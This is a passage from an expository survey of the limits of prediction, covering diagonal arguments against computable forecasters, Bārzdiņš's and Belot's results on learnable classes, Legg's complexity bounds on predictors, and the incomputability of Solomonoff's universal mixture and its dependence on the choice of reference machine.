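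When applied to Laplace's rule, the construction again gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, provided it chooses 1 whenever the two probabilities are equal. The rule assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, 1/2 and 4/9 to the first eight symbols, which multiply to 1/630. Its log loss on these symbols is about 9.3 bits, compared with 8 bits for a forecaster who assigns 1/2 every time.

A program that computes two probabilities to ever more digits may never establish that they are equal, which leaves a technical gap in the argument. Legg explains that approximations are enough to close it. If the program computes each forecast to within 0.01 and picks the symbol with the lower estimate, the true forecast for that symbol is at most 0.51, so the loss is still at least 0.97 bits per round.

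Solomonoff's mixture over all computable environments detects every computable pattern, as Putnam demanded, so it cannot be computable. Approximating it with a program does not solve the problem, because different computable approximations do not always come to agree (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*).

### Calibration and the debate of 1985

Calibration is a more modest goal than convergence. It requires only that, for example, the event occurs about 30% of the time when the forecast is 30%. In 1985 the statistician David Oakes argued that no forecasting rule can be calibrated on every sequence. Legg reports that Philip Dawid made the same point about any statistical forecasting system.

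The construction resembles Putnam's. The next symbol is 1 whenever the forecast probability of 1 is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A 1 therefore occurs in every round with a forecast below 1/2 and in no other round.

With Laplace's rule, this gives the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The forecast probability of a 1 is exactly 1/2 before each 0, and rises from 1/3 towards 1/2 before each 1. The average forecast and the share of ones both approach 1/2, so comparing them over the whole record does not reveal the failure. To see it, one must separate the forecasts of exactly 1/2 from the lower ones.

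The forecaster's own probabilities do not reveal this failure in advance. They assign the first n symbols of the sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so the forecaster gives the whole sequence probability zero. A forecaster can therefore be coherent and confident but still miscalibrated.

Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature need not be computable, which counts against any plan to secure calibration by considering only computable data. Even if nature is computable, the construction gives, for any computable forecasting rule, a computable sequence on which the rule fails.

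Each sequence built this way defeats one forecaster, but another computable forecaster predicts it perfectly. Vladimir V'yugin strengthened the result with an efficient randomized procedure. According to Legg, it produces sequences that, with high probability, computable forecasting systems cannot predict. Tossing a fair coin would not achieve this, because a constant forecast of 1/2 gives the correct probability for every toss. V'yugin's sequences must also be incomputable with high probability, since each computable sequence has a computable forecaster that predicts it.

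All these constructions use the forecast to choose the symbol. A forecaster can regain calibration by drawing each forecast at random after the symbol has been fixed.

### The classes that a program can learn

The diagonal argument rules out learning all computable sequences but leaves many large classes learnable. Suppose the sequences in a class can be listed so that a single program, which always halts, returns the jth symbol of the ith sequence for any i and j. A predictor can then predict the next symbol using the first sequence on the list that agrees with the data so far. Each wrong guess eliminates at least one sequence, so if the true sequence is in position 50, the predictor makes at most 49 errors. This method goes back to E. Mark Gold's work on learning in the 1960s.

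Jānis Bārzdiņš proved that a computable predictor can learn a class of computable sequences exactly when the class lies inside one that a program can list. The method just described shows that every such class is learnable. For the converse, Belot observes that any predictor can continue any finite string by repeatedly adding its own guess. If the predictor learns a sequence, all its guesses are right after some finite beginning, so the sequence is one of these continuations. A program can list the continuations of all finite strings.

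For example, one can list all sequences whose nth symbol some program prints within n² steps. The listing program cuts off any program that runs over time and fills in zeros from that point, so every entry is complete. The same method works for any computable time limit. Bārzdiņš's theorem also includes the converse, that every learnable class lies within some such limit on computing resources. Lenore and Manuel Blum, as Belot quotes them, took the theorem to show that "the extrapolable sequences are the ones that can be computed rapidly."

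No program can list exactly the computable sequences. If one could, changing the jth symbol of the jth sequence for every j would produce a computable sequence that differs from every entry on the list. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) points out that a program can list the larger class of lower semicomputable candidates, which includes the computable ones. Some of these candidates have programs that never finish on certain inputs.

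Even quite simple classes of sequences can be unlearnable. Belot considers all computable binary sequences in which the proportion of zeros approaches 0. A computable predictor that learned them all would have to guess 1 after any beginning followed by enough ones, because the sequence might contain no more zeros. We can therefore construct a sequence by adding a long run of ones until the predictor guesses 1, adding a zero, and repeating with ever longer runs. This sequence belongs to the class, and the predictor is wrong at every inserted zero. Yet a predictor that always guesses 1 is wrong in only a vanishing share of rounds on every sequence in the class, so the class is unlearnable only if learning requires errors to stop completely.

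The requirement that a predictor always give an answer also limits what it can learn. Under a fixed numbering of all programs, a sequence is self-describing if it begins with k ones and a zero and program number k generates it. One can predict any such sequence by counting the ones and then running program k. But if the sequence is not self-describing, program k may never produce the next symbol, in which case this method never gives an answer. Belot shows that no predictor that always answers can learn every self-describing sequence.

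### How rare success is

A predictor that fails on one sequence may fail on few others or on many. Belot measures the size of the set of sequences on which a predictor fails using meagreness, a standard topological notion of smallness. It can be defined by a game in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding a finite block of symbols. A set of sequences is meagre if the player who moves second can always force the resulting sequence to lie outside the set.

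The sequences on which a given predictor's share of errors goes to zero form a meagre set. On every turn, the second player can run the predictor and keep adding the opposite of its guess until it has been wrong on at least half of all symbols so far. The share of errors therefore reaches at least one half infinitely often, whatever the opponent does. The table shows Belot's results for this and other standards of success.

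| Predictor and data | Standard of success | Sequences or environments learned |
|---|---|---|
| Any predictor, any sequence | No errors after some round | Countably many, out of uncountably many |
| Any predictor, any sequence | Share of errors goes to zero | Uncountably many, but a meagre set |
| Computable predictor, computable sequences | Either of the above | A set that a computable strategy can avoid in the game |
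| Any probabilistic forecaster, any environment | Forecasts become accurate except in a vanishing share of rounds | Uncountably many, but a meagre set |

Incomputable predictors face the same limits when the data can be any sequence. Proving the results for computable sequences requires the version of the game with a computable strategy, because there are only countably many computable sequences and counting them cannot separate successes from failures.

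Belot also shows that choosing any predictor means giving up sequences that another predictor would learn. Every deterministic predictor has an "evil twin" that always makes the opposite guess and succeeds on an entirely different set of sequences. Probabilistic forecasters have such twins too. They are also harder to improve by adding candidates than deterministic predictors are to repair, because mixing in new environments preserves strong merging but can spoil convergence on the next symbol. In an example by Ryabko and Hutter that Belot cites, a forecaster converges in every late round, but after it is mixed with another forecaster, it converges only if a vanishing share of rounds is ignored.

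A meagre set can have probability 1. For example, the sequences in which the share of ones tends to 1/2 form a meagre set, since the second player can add ones on every turn until they make up 90% of the string. But a fair coin produces a sequence in this set with probability 1. A predictor that succeeds only on a meagre set may therefore still be almost certain to succeed in the environment it faces. Belot's results show that no predictor works on most sequences in the topological sense, but they don't give the probability of failure in a particular application.

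Many standard methods take both data and a model that states the user's assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude from the unavoidable choice that one should judge such methods by how well they perform relative to that model. A Bayesian mixture is one such method, and its model is the list of candidates and their weights. On this view, cross-validation is better than its reverse because it does well relative to the candidates the user supplies, whether or not the world in general favours learning.

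## Why a powerful predictor must itself be complex

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, and one that learns all sequences up to a given complexity must itself be roughly that complex. Legg proved in 2006 that both limits hold even with unlimited time, memory and data. He also showed that beyond a certain level of complexity, nobody can prove that a given predictor learns all such sequences.

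A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no errors after some round, however late. Let Cₙ be the set of infinite binary sequences that programs of at most n bits can generate, and let Pₙ be the set of computable predictors that learn every sequence in Cₙ. For example, a predictor in P₁₀₀₀ learns every infinite binary sequence that a program of at most 125 bytes can generate.

### Short predictors for complex sequences

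A predictor can be far simpler than a sequence it learns. Suppose a sequence begins with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. Any program that prints it needs about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it. It is wrong about 500,000 times at the start, but those errors don't count under the definition of learning.

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), gives a less trivial example. The predictor looks for a way to split the data into an opening part and a block that repeats from then on. It tries short openings and short blocks first, and predicts that the first block that fits will keep repeating. This predictor needs only a few lines of code, and it learns every sequence that eventually repeats. If the block consists of a million random bits, the sequence stays complex no matter how much of its beginning is removed. The predictor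 still learns it, because it copies the block from the data.

Conversely, no computable sequence needs a predictor much longer than its own program, since a predictor can ignore the data and run that program.

### The lower bound

These examples suggest that one short predictor might learn every sequence up to some high complexity. To see why it cannot, take any predictor p in Pₙ. Reversing its guesses gives a computable sequence ω that p never learns, and the reversing loop adds only a fixed number of bits, c. Since p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, ω must have a complexity above n. Hence

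n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

and so K(p) > n − c. If the loop takes 50 bits, for example, every predictor in P₁₀₀₀ has a complexity above 950 bits.

Here K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p, so padding a simple predictor with useless code does not increase K(p). Legg adds that the proof still works if the measure of complexity also counts computing time or memory, because reversing a single bit takes almost none of either.

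Under the bound, a predictor can be complex without being powerful. For example, one that takes its guesses from a table of a million random bits may learn very little. Some improvements in forecasting also require little extra code. The predictor for repeating sequences is only slightly longer than the one that always guesses 0, but it learns far more.

### Storing a single number

About n bits are also enough for a predictor in Pₙ. The natural method is to run every program of at most n bits and follow one whose output agrees with the data, but some of these programs eventually stop producing symbols, and others take a very long time to produce the next one. A predictor that waits for all of them may never make a prediction, and stopping the wait too early may rule out the right program.

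Legg's solution is to store in the predictor the number h of programs of at most n bits that never stop producing output. To guess the symbol in round k + 1, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have produced k + 1 symbols. It then picks an output whose first k symbols match the data and guesses that output's next symbol. If several outputs match, it uses the one whose program comes first in a fixed order. If none match, it guesses a fixed symbol.

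This predictor always answers, because at least h programs eventually produce k + 1 symbols. Only finitely many programs of at most n bits ever stop producing output, so after some round none of those can reach k + 1 symbols. From then on, the h programs that do are exactly those that never stop, and the true program is among them. Any of them that generates a different sequence eventually disagrees with the data, so once k is large enough only the true sequence matches.

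For n = 1,000, there are 2^1001 − 1 strings of at most 1,000 bits, so 1,001 bits are enough to write down h. Marking where h ends takes about 2 log 1001 ≈ 20 more bits. The predictor therefore needs about 1,021 bits plus its fixed code, or n + O(log n) bits in general. Up to constants that depend on the reference machine, the shortest predictor in P₁₀₀₀ has between 1,000 and 1,021 bits.

The predictor exists, but no general method can write it, because none can find h. If a short program could compute h from n, the predictor would only have to store n, which takes fewer than 20 bits when n is 1,000. That would violate the lower bound, so nearly all the bits of h are incompressible.

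The predictor can also take an extremely long time to learn. For example, a short program can print 10^100 zeros and then stop. Until about round 10^100, the predictor may count this program as one of the h programs and stop before a slower program has produced the right symbol. The longest finite output of a program of at most n bits grows faster than any computable function of n, so the proof gives no computable limit on when the errors end. Solomonoff's incomputable predictor, by comparison, makes at most about n errors on any sequence in Cₙ.

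### Sequences that defeat every short predictor

The lower bound implies that each short predictor fails on some sequence, which may differ from one predictor to another. Legg also shows that for every n, there is a single computable sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits learns, although a program of n + O(log n) bits generates it.

The construction starts with a combined predictor, which stores the number of valid predictors among the programs shorter than n bits. A program is a valid predictor if it halts with a guess on every input. In each round, the combined predictor runs all the short programs on all strings up to the current length, until the stored number of programs have given a guess for every string. It then copies the guess of whichever of those programs has made the fewest errors so far. Reversing each of the combined predictor's guesses gives the hard sequence.

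Once the list of candidates stops changing, the candidate with the fewest errors so far is wrong in every round. Suppose that one candidate made only 10 errors in total. The combined predictor would then copy only candidates with at most 10 errors. It could copy each of them at most 11 times before its errors exceeded 10, so the N candidates could supply predictions for at most 11N rounds. But the sequence is infinite, and the same argument applies to any finite number of errors, so every candidate must make infinitely many.

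A longer predictor can learn the sequence, for instance by running the program that generates it. Legg concludes that the extra length must contain information that the predictor does not get from observing the sequence.

### One short predictor for all but the slowest sequences

The difficulty comes from computing time. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol, for all large enough n, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It then finds the first program, in a fixed order, that has produced at least n + 1 symbols and agrees with the data, and predicts that program's next symbol.

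From some round on, the true program always passes this test. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order, and those that print a wrong symbol or stop printing eventually fail the test for good. Any others print the true sequence, so following them gives the right guess.

Legg notes that faster-growing computable time limits would also work. Each one adds to the predictor's length only the bits needed to describe it. If a sequence requires a long predictor, any program that generates it must therefore exceed every time limit with a short description infinitely often. The same is true of memory limits, because a halting computation that uses t cells of memory runs for at most 2^t steps (*Algorithmic Pseudorandomness in Quantum Setups*, 2014), so a memory limit is also a time limit.

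The table compares four predictors, each with a sequence that it fails to learn.

| Predictor | Length | What it learns | A sequence it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 0 | Short and fixed | Sequences that end in zeros | 1, 1, 1, ... |
| Continues a repeating block | Short and fixed | Sequences that eventually repeat | The binary digits of √2 |
| Runs programs for 2^(n+1) steps | Short and fixed | Sequences whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps | Its own guesses reversed, at about 4ⁿ steps for the nth symbol |
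| Stores h for n = 1,000 | About 1,021 bits plus fixed code | All sequences of complexity up to 1,000 | Its own guesses reversed, with a complexity slightly above 1,000 |

The missed sequence in the third row has a very short program, so low complexity does not make a sequence easy to learn. Raising the time limit to 5ⁿ steps would let a predictor of almost the same length learn it, but that predictor would miss a sequence that takes longer to compute.

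### What no proof can establish

Legg's last theorem limits what can be proved about predictors. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a program can check. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) summarizes Gregory Chaitin's result from the 1970s that no formal system can prove K(x) ≥ c once c is large enough. Most long strings are that complex, but the system cannot prove it for any particular string. Legg's theorem applies the same idea to membership in Pₙ. For every consistent formal system that can express such statements, there is a number m such that, for all n > m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor belongs to Pₙ.

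To prove this, we can write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until one shows, for some specific p, that p belongs to Pₙ. The program then prints p and halts. The axioms, proof checker and search loop take a fixed number of bits, B. Encoding n takes about log n + 2 log log n more bits, or 17 for n = 1,000.

Suppose the search for n = 1,000 succeeds. The predictor it prints then has a complexity of at most about B + 17, because the search program is a description of it. But every predictor in P₁₀₀₀ has a complexity above 1,000 − c. If B + c + 17 is less than 1,000, both cannot be true, so the search never ends and no such proof exists. The same holds for every larger n, since n grows much faster than log n. (The 2006 paper prints one inequality in this proof the wrong way round, which Legg and colleagues corrected in 2008.)

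This argument assumes that the system proves only true statements, but consistency is enough if the system includes basic arithmetic. Such a system could also prove that p has a complexity above 1,000 − c. Running the search program would refute that claim, so the system would be inconsistent.

Legg estimates that m is "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, but gives no calculation. Since m is roughly B + c, his estimate implies that the axioms and the proof checker fit into about 125 bytes. On a machine with a less compact language, m would be larger.

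An extra axiom can remove the obstacle for a particular n. Suppose we add the true statement that exactly h programs of at most 1,000 bits never stop producing output, with the actual number in place of h. A short proof then shows that the predictor that stores h belongs to P₁₀₀₀. This is consistent with the theorem because the new axiom adds about 1,000 bits to B, supplying information that the original axioms lacked.

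### Must the work become experimental?

Legg concluded from these results that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He argued that such predictors must be complex, and that complex theories are hard to analyse and, past some level of complexity, impossible to analyse even in principle. He applied the same conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict the results of their actions.

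The theorem limits what mathematics can prove, but experiments cannot show that a predictor belongs to Pₙ either. A predictor in Pₙ must eventually stop making errors on each sequence in Cₙ, and a predictor that has been right about a sequence for a long time may still be wrong later. The lower bound also applies to automated search by trial and error. If the search program and the data it uses have a combined description much shorter than n bits, the program can never print a predictor in Pₙ.

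They also leave open how much is lost by giving up on Pₙ. Failing to learn one sequence in Cₙ excludes a predictor from Pₙ, even if it quickly learns all the others. Legg's thesis also defines a measure of machine intelligence that averages performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. He wrote that he knew of no comparable limit on how well computable agents could score on that average.

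The sequences that require long predictors also have little practical relevance. If the 100th symbol of a sequence takes 2^100 steps to compute, a computer that performs a trillion steps a second needs about 40 billion years to produce it. Legg called such sequences practically impossible to compute. Anyone whose data come from a process that runs at a reasonable speed can ignore them, and the short predictor with the 2ⁿ limit learns all the others.

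That predictor is no more practical. After 100 symbols, it would have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. Legg recognized that limiting only the sequences makes the problem trivial in theory but leaves it unsolved in practice. He suggested also limiting the predictor's resources and asking how quickly it learns, which he expected to be much harder to analyse. Some sequences that are quick to generate, such as the output of cryptographic generators, may still be infeasible to predict.

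Functions that are easy to compute can still be slow to learn. In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) study a related problem in which a learner sees examples of a function's inputs and outputs and must eventually settle on a correct program. They prove that all functions computable in polynomial time are learnable in this sense. If each example comes with a rough upper bound on the computing time, every computable function is learnable too.

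For functions computable in linear time, the sets of examples that would let a learner identify a function early cannot in general be computable or of polynomial size, even if the learner sees each step of the program's computation on its tape.

### Proving less than full generality

Membership in Pₙ is only one of many properties one might prove of a predictor. A short proof shows that the predictor with the 2ⁿ limit learns every sequence within that limit. This class includes sequences of any complexity, such as a repeating block of a million random bits. Legg's threshold of about 1,000 bits therefore limits only proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity, not the complexity of the sequences it can provably learn.

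Legg and colleagues present both kinds of result in one paper. In the first half, they give guarantees for Bayesian learners, such as the bound on a mixture's total error. They also mention methods that combine the advice of several forecasters, with bounds that require no assumption about how the data arise. These results show how much is still possible when the candidates are limited to a suitable list. In the second half, they repeat Legg's theorems and conclude that there is "no hope" for an implementable algorithm that can learn any computable data.

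Such a list can be very broad. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) combines the forecasts of a growing collection of primitive-recursive predictors, whose programs contain only loops with a number of repetitions fixed before the loop begins. The paper uses this class as a standard of comparison and does not claim practical efficiency, since a primitive-recursive program may need more time and memory than any real computer has. It also suggests applying the same method to narrower classes, such as predictors with an explicit time limit.

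By 2008 Legg recommended a similar direction. He wrote that even weak limits on the time needed to compute the sequences remove many of the theoretical problems, and that the goal should be to predict such sequences efficiently. It was an open problem how best to define the right class of sequences. He thought someone might first discover an elegant algorithm that efficiently predicts many kinds of sequence, and that the sequences it predicted well would then define a natural measure of complexity.

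## Solomonoff's incomputable predictor and what it costs

One way around the diagonal argument is to restrict the class of sequences. Solomonoff and Levin instead enlarged the list of candidate environments until it contained its own Bayesian mixture. The forecasts of this mixture, M, converge to the true probabilities in every computable environment, within an error bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978, but no program can compute them.

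### A list that contains its own mixture

Sterkenburg explains the idea by analogy with ordinary computable functions. No program can list exactly the functions whose programs always halt, for the same reason that none can list exactly the computable sequences. But a program can list all programs, including those that never halt on some inputs. That list includes the diagonal program, which takes an input i, runs program i on it and adds 1. If the diagonal program is program d on the list, running it on input d produces no contradiction, because it never halts.

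The counterpart in prediction is a monotone machine, which reads a stream of input bits and prints a stream of symbols that it cannot erase. If the input bits come from tosses of a fair coin, the machine acts as an environment. For a universal monotone machine U, the probability that the output begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The sum runs over the inputs p that make U print x and that have no shorter beginning which already does so.

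Some inputs make the machine print x and then nothing more, either because it halts or because it computes forever without printing. These inputs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M is a semimeasure: M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). The difference is the probability that the output ends after x.

M is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach M(x) from below. The program runs all inputs in parallel and adds 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever an input p produces x. We can't tell how close the total is to M(x), because an input that has printed nothing for a long time may still print x. Levin proved that a program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with some repetitions, and that M dominates them all. M is itself on the list, so the class contains its own universal mixture. Feeding coin tosses to a universal machine and averaging the list with computable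 weights produce the same family of predictors, which contains infinitely many versions of M.

This solution depends on the missing probability. Suppose a program can approximate a true probability measure from below. For any string x, one minus the sum of the lower bounds for all other strings of the same length is an upper bound on the probability of x. The two bounds converge, so the measure is computable and the diagonal argument applies to it.

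Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, compared seven classes of measures and semimeasures and asked, for every pair, whether a member of one dominates all members of the other. No computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures. Of the seven classes, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest that a limit-computable predictor can dominate, which is why Hutter singles them out. He adds that a limit-computable predictor can also dominate some larger classes outside the seven. Jürgen Schmidhuber found one such class that also contains its own mixture.

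### Forecasts that no program can approach from below

The forecast M(1|x) = M(x1)/M(x) is a ratio of two numbers that a program can approximate from below. The approximate ratio can rise or fall as the program runs, and a later value may be no better than an earlier one. Suppose the current estimates of M(x1) and M(x) are 0.006 and 0.010, which gives a forecast of 0.6. If the program then finds more inputs that print x, the estimate of M(x) might rise to 0.015, and the forecast would fall to 0.4. If some of those inputs go on to print a 1, the estimate of M(x1) might rise to 0.012, and the forecast would rise to 0.8.

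Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate M's forecasts from below. If a program could do so for every string, then whenever the forecast of a 1 exceeded 1/2, the program's approximation would eventually exceed 1/2 too. We could then run the program in parallel on longer and longer runs of ones until one of its approximations exceeded 1/2. This search must succeed, because the sequence 1, 1, 1, ... is computable and so M's forecast of a 1 converges to 1 on it. We then write down the run of ones that the search found and add a zero.

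We then search for a second run of ones after which M again gives 1 a probability above 1/2. This search also succeeds, because the string so far, followed by ones forever, is a computable sequence. We add another zero and repeat. This produces a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros, and M gives 1 a probability above 1/2 before each of them. M therefore fails to converge on a computable sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

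Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, worked out exactly how incomputable several versions of M are. The normalised version rescales the next-symbol probabilities in each round so that they sum to 1. Another version leaves out all programs that print only finitely many symbols.

| Version of M | Probability of a string | Forecast of the next symbol |
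|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
| Normalised M | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| M without programs that stop printing | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |

No entry in the first two rows can move to an easier level. The entries in the last row hold for reference machines that Leike and Hutter specially constructed. On such a machine, any method that computed these probabilities in the limit would also determine in the limit whether certain programs print forever, and no method can do that.

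A limit-computable forecast has what Leike and Hutter call an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the correct one if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. Ordinary computers cannot approximate forecasts that are not limit-computable, so Leike and Hutter require any ideal model of learning to be at least limit-computable, and M meets this requirement.

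Sterkenburg doubts that this makes M usable. Anyone using M would have to stop the approximation in each round to issue a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and the diagonal argument applies to it. If no program can make that decision, having an approximation does not help the user.

Putnam's argument also rules out a best predictor among all the limit-computable ones. An oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. A computer with this oracle can compute every limit-computable forecast, so for any limit-computable predictor it can build a sequence that reverses each of the predictor's guesses. That sequence is itself limit-computable, and the predictor fails on it. If we admit semimeasures that a computer with the oracle can approach from below, there is again a universal mixture, but its forecasts are again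 ratios, and Sterkenburg's proof applies to them. Both proofs also work at every higher level.

If computability no longer matters, he asks, why not use the plain mixture of all computable measures? Its probabilities sum to 1, and the only assumption is that a computable process generates the data. Defenders answer that this mixture is probably even harder to approximate. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, conjecture that it is not even limit-computable, because building it requires knowing which programs on the list define true measures.

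### Random sequences on which M fails

M converges with probability 1 by Solomonoff's theorem, but it can still fail on individual sequences. The exceptions might all be atypical, such as a run of heads from a fair coin. Per Martin-Löf made this idea precise by defining a sequence as random for μ if it passes every effective statistical test, such as the test that the share of heads approaches the coin's bias. Levin showed that a sequence is random in this sense exactly when, for some constant c, M never gives its first n symbols more than c times their probability under μ. This means that M's cumulative log loss is never more than log c bits below the informed predictor's.

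Hutter and Muchnik proved that some versions of M do not converge on every random sequence, even though randomness can be defined in terms of M. They construct a sequence α that is roughly the first, in dictionary order, of the binary sequences that are random for a fair coin. The nth symbol of α is 0 if M assigns the first n symbols, ending in that 0, a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. A program can compute successive approximations to α that only ever move later in dictionary order.

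They then define a semimeasure ν that spreads probability over the sequences before α as a fair coin would, and gives none to the sequences after it. Wherever α continues with a 0, a 1 would give a sequence after α, so ν forecasts the 0 with certainty. A mixture of eight-ninths ν and one-ninth M is still universal, because it contains M. In about a quarter of all rounds, α has a 0 followed by a 1, and the mixture gives that 0 a probability of at least 2/3 instead of the correct 1/2.

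Where α continues with a 1, ν gives the 1 a probability of at most 1/2, and the mixture's extra losses there cancel its gains from these forecasts to within a constant. Total log loss can therefore stay close to the informed predictor's even though the individual forecasts never converge.

A fair coin has probability zero of producing α, so the failure hardly matters in practice. It occurs because the enlarged list includes the semimeasure ν. A list of computable measures would exclude ν, which is not computable because its total probability is α read as a binary fraction. Hutter and Muchnik prove that the mixture of all computable measures does converge on every random sequence.

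They also construct a lower semicomputable mixture, W, that converges on every random sequence. Its candidates are the computable measures and some semimeasures that nearly sum to 1 up to a certain length and assign zero to every longer string. W does not dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and its error bound grows with the position of μ on the list of candidates, whereas M's bound grows only with the logarithm of that position. In 2007 they left open whether some other version of M converges on every random sequence.

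Hutter's 2003 paper had already shown that dominance alone was not enough to settle the question. Its example is a mixture of two coins with biases 1/4 and 1/2. If the share of ones in a sequence stays close enough to 0.37, the two coins' total log losses remain within a constant of each other. Neither coin's weight then goes to zero, so the forecast never converges to either bias, even though the sequence is random for both coins by the mixture's standard. A mixture of all coins with rational biases has no such gap between biases, and its forecast converges on every sequence that is random for one of its coins by that mixture's standard.

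### When only some symbols are predictable

In some sequences, only part of the data follows a simple rule. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which each even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. A person would quickly learn to predict the even bits, but Solomonoff's theorem does not guarantee that M will, because the theorem assumes that a computable process generates the whole sequence.

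Classification has the same form when treated as sequence prediction. A fairly simple rule may map pictures of handwritten characters to their labels even if no computable distribution generates the pictures.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that M's forecasts for the even bits do not always converge to certainty, but that normalised M's do. The result for normalised M covers any computable rule that may abstain but is always right when it predicts the next bit. If the rule predicts infinitely often, normalised M's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 in those rounds. The theorem gives no bound on how many errors normalised M makes in them.

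In the proof, a program that prints a wrong bit halts as soon as the rule reveals the error. The wrong continuations then have about as much weight as programs that print one finite string and halt. Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky proved, in an unpublished theorem, that along any infinite sequence, the weight of such halting programs tends to zero as a share of the weight of all programs that print the data so far. The share of the wrong continuations therefore tends to zero too.

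This also shows where M fails. Normalising can only raise the probability of the wrong bit, so M's probability for that bit must also tend to zero. The probability that M gives to there being no further symbol does not tend to zero. A predictor that always guesses the likelier symbol under M would make only finitely many errors on the even bits. The failure affects the probabilities and any loss that depends on them.

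A version of the theorem covers rules that give an answer on the actual sequence but may run forever on others. For example, if a sequence consists of programs that halt, each followed by the first bit of its output, normalised M eventually predicts these output bits with near certainty.

Normalised M is no longer lower semicomputable, only limit-computable. Sterkenburg thinks this again raises the question of which class of predictors is the right one. If a limit-computable measure is acceptable, he asks, why not use a mixture of all limit-computable measures?

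### The freedom to choose a machine

Each version of M depends on a reference machine. Changing the machine changes M by at most a constant factor, much as it changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most an additive constant, but that factor can be arbitrarily large.

Neth illustrates the consequences with a string of ten zeros. On an ordinary machine, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so one would expect another zero. But a designer can build a machine V that prints ten zeros and then ones forever if its first input bit is 1, and otherwise runs the rest of the input on an ordinary machine U. V is universal, and its version of M gives ten zeros followed by endless ones a probability of at least 1/2. If U's version gives ten zeros a probability of 0.1, then V's version gives them 0.55, and the probability it assigns to a 1 coming next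 is at least about 91%.

V's total log loss exceeds U's by at most one bit on any sequence, because V gives every string at least half the probability that U gives it. The theorems about total loss therefore give nearly the same guarantees for both machines, even though their predictions for the eleventh symbol differ.

A larger constant allows a longer disagreement. A mixture that gives M a weight of only 2^(−1000) and a fair coin the remaining weight is still universal, but after 900 zeros in a row it gives the next zero a probability of almost exactly 1/2. The same construction works with any other computable forecaster in place of the coin, so a designer can make a universal predictor imitate that forecaster for as long as they wish, provided that the forecaster gives the data nonzero probability.

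Neth connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 puzzle. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, so we cannot tell from the data which pattern will continue. "Green" is simpler in English, but "grue" is simpler in a language that has it as a basic term. M does not resolve the puzzle without a reason to prefer one machine to another.

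Rathmanner and Hutter offer one defence, an appeal to natural machines, but they cannot define what makes a machine natural. Hutter and Muchnik suggest defining classes of machines by the desirable properties of their predictors, such as convergence on all random sequences, and then proving that some machine's predictor has them all. Neither proposal identifies a particular machine.

The other defence, which Rathmanner and Hutter also discuss, is that the choice stops mattering in the long run. Any two versions of M dominate each other. Neth simplifies by treating them as ordinary probability measures and applies the Blackwell-Dubins theorem. Each version then assigns probability 1 to their forecasts about the whole future converging. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and there are individual sequences on which the forecasts of two versions never converge. Neth accepts for the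 sake of argument that such convergence gives the theory some objectivity.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that M is incomputable, and its defenders reply that it can be approximated. One can search for programs for a fixed time, compute with those found, and improve the result by allowing more time. Solomonoff called M a "gold standard" for systems that learn.

Neth argues that this reply undermines the appeal to convergence. An approximation that people can use must be computable, and he assumes it should also be a true probability measure, since forecasters with incoherent probabilities accept bets that are certain to lose money. Putnam's construction shows that every such measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. These sequences may differ between two approximations, so one may give positive probability to an event to which the other gives zero. The Blackwell-Dubins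 theorem then no longer applies.

Forecaster A models the sequence as fair coin flips, while forecaster B divides its prior equally between that model and the hypothesis that every symbol is 0. After ten zeros, B gives the all-zeros hypothesis a probability of 1024/1025, or 99.9%, while A still gives it zero, and each further zero widens the gap. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one forecaster gives positive probability to an event to which another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same data.

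Defenders of Solomonoff's theory can argue that convergence makes the choice of machine harmless, but then their predictor is incomputable, so nobody can use it. If they rely on approximations instead, the choice of machine may always affect the predictions, and so may the method of approximation.

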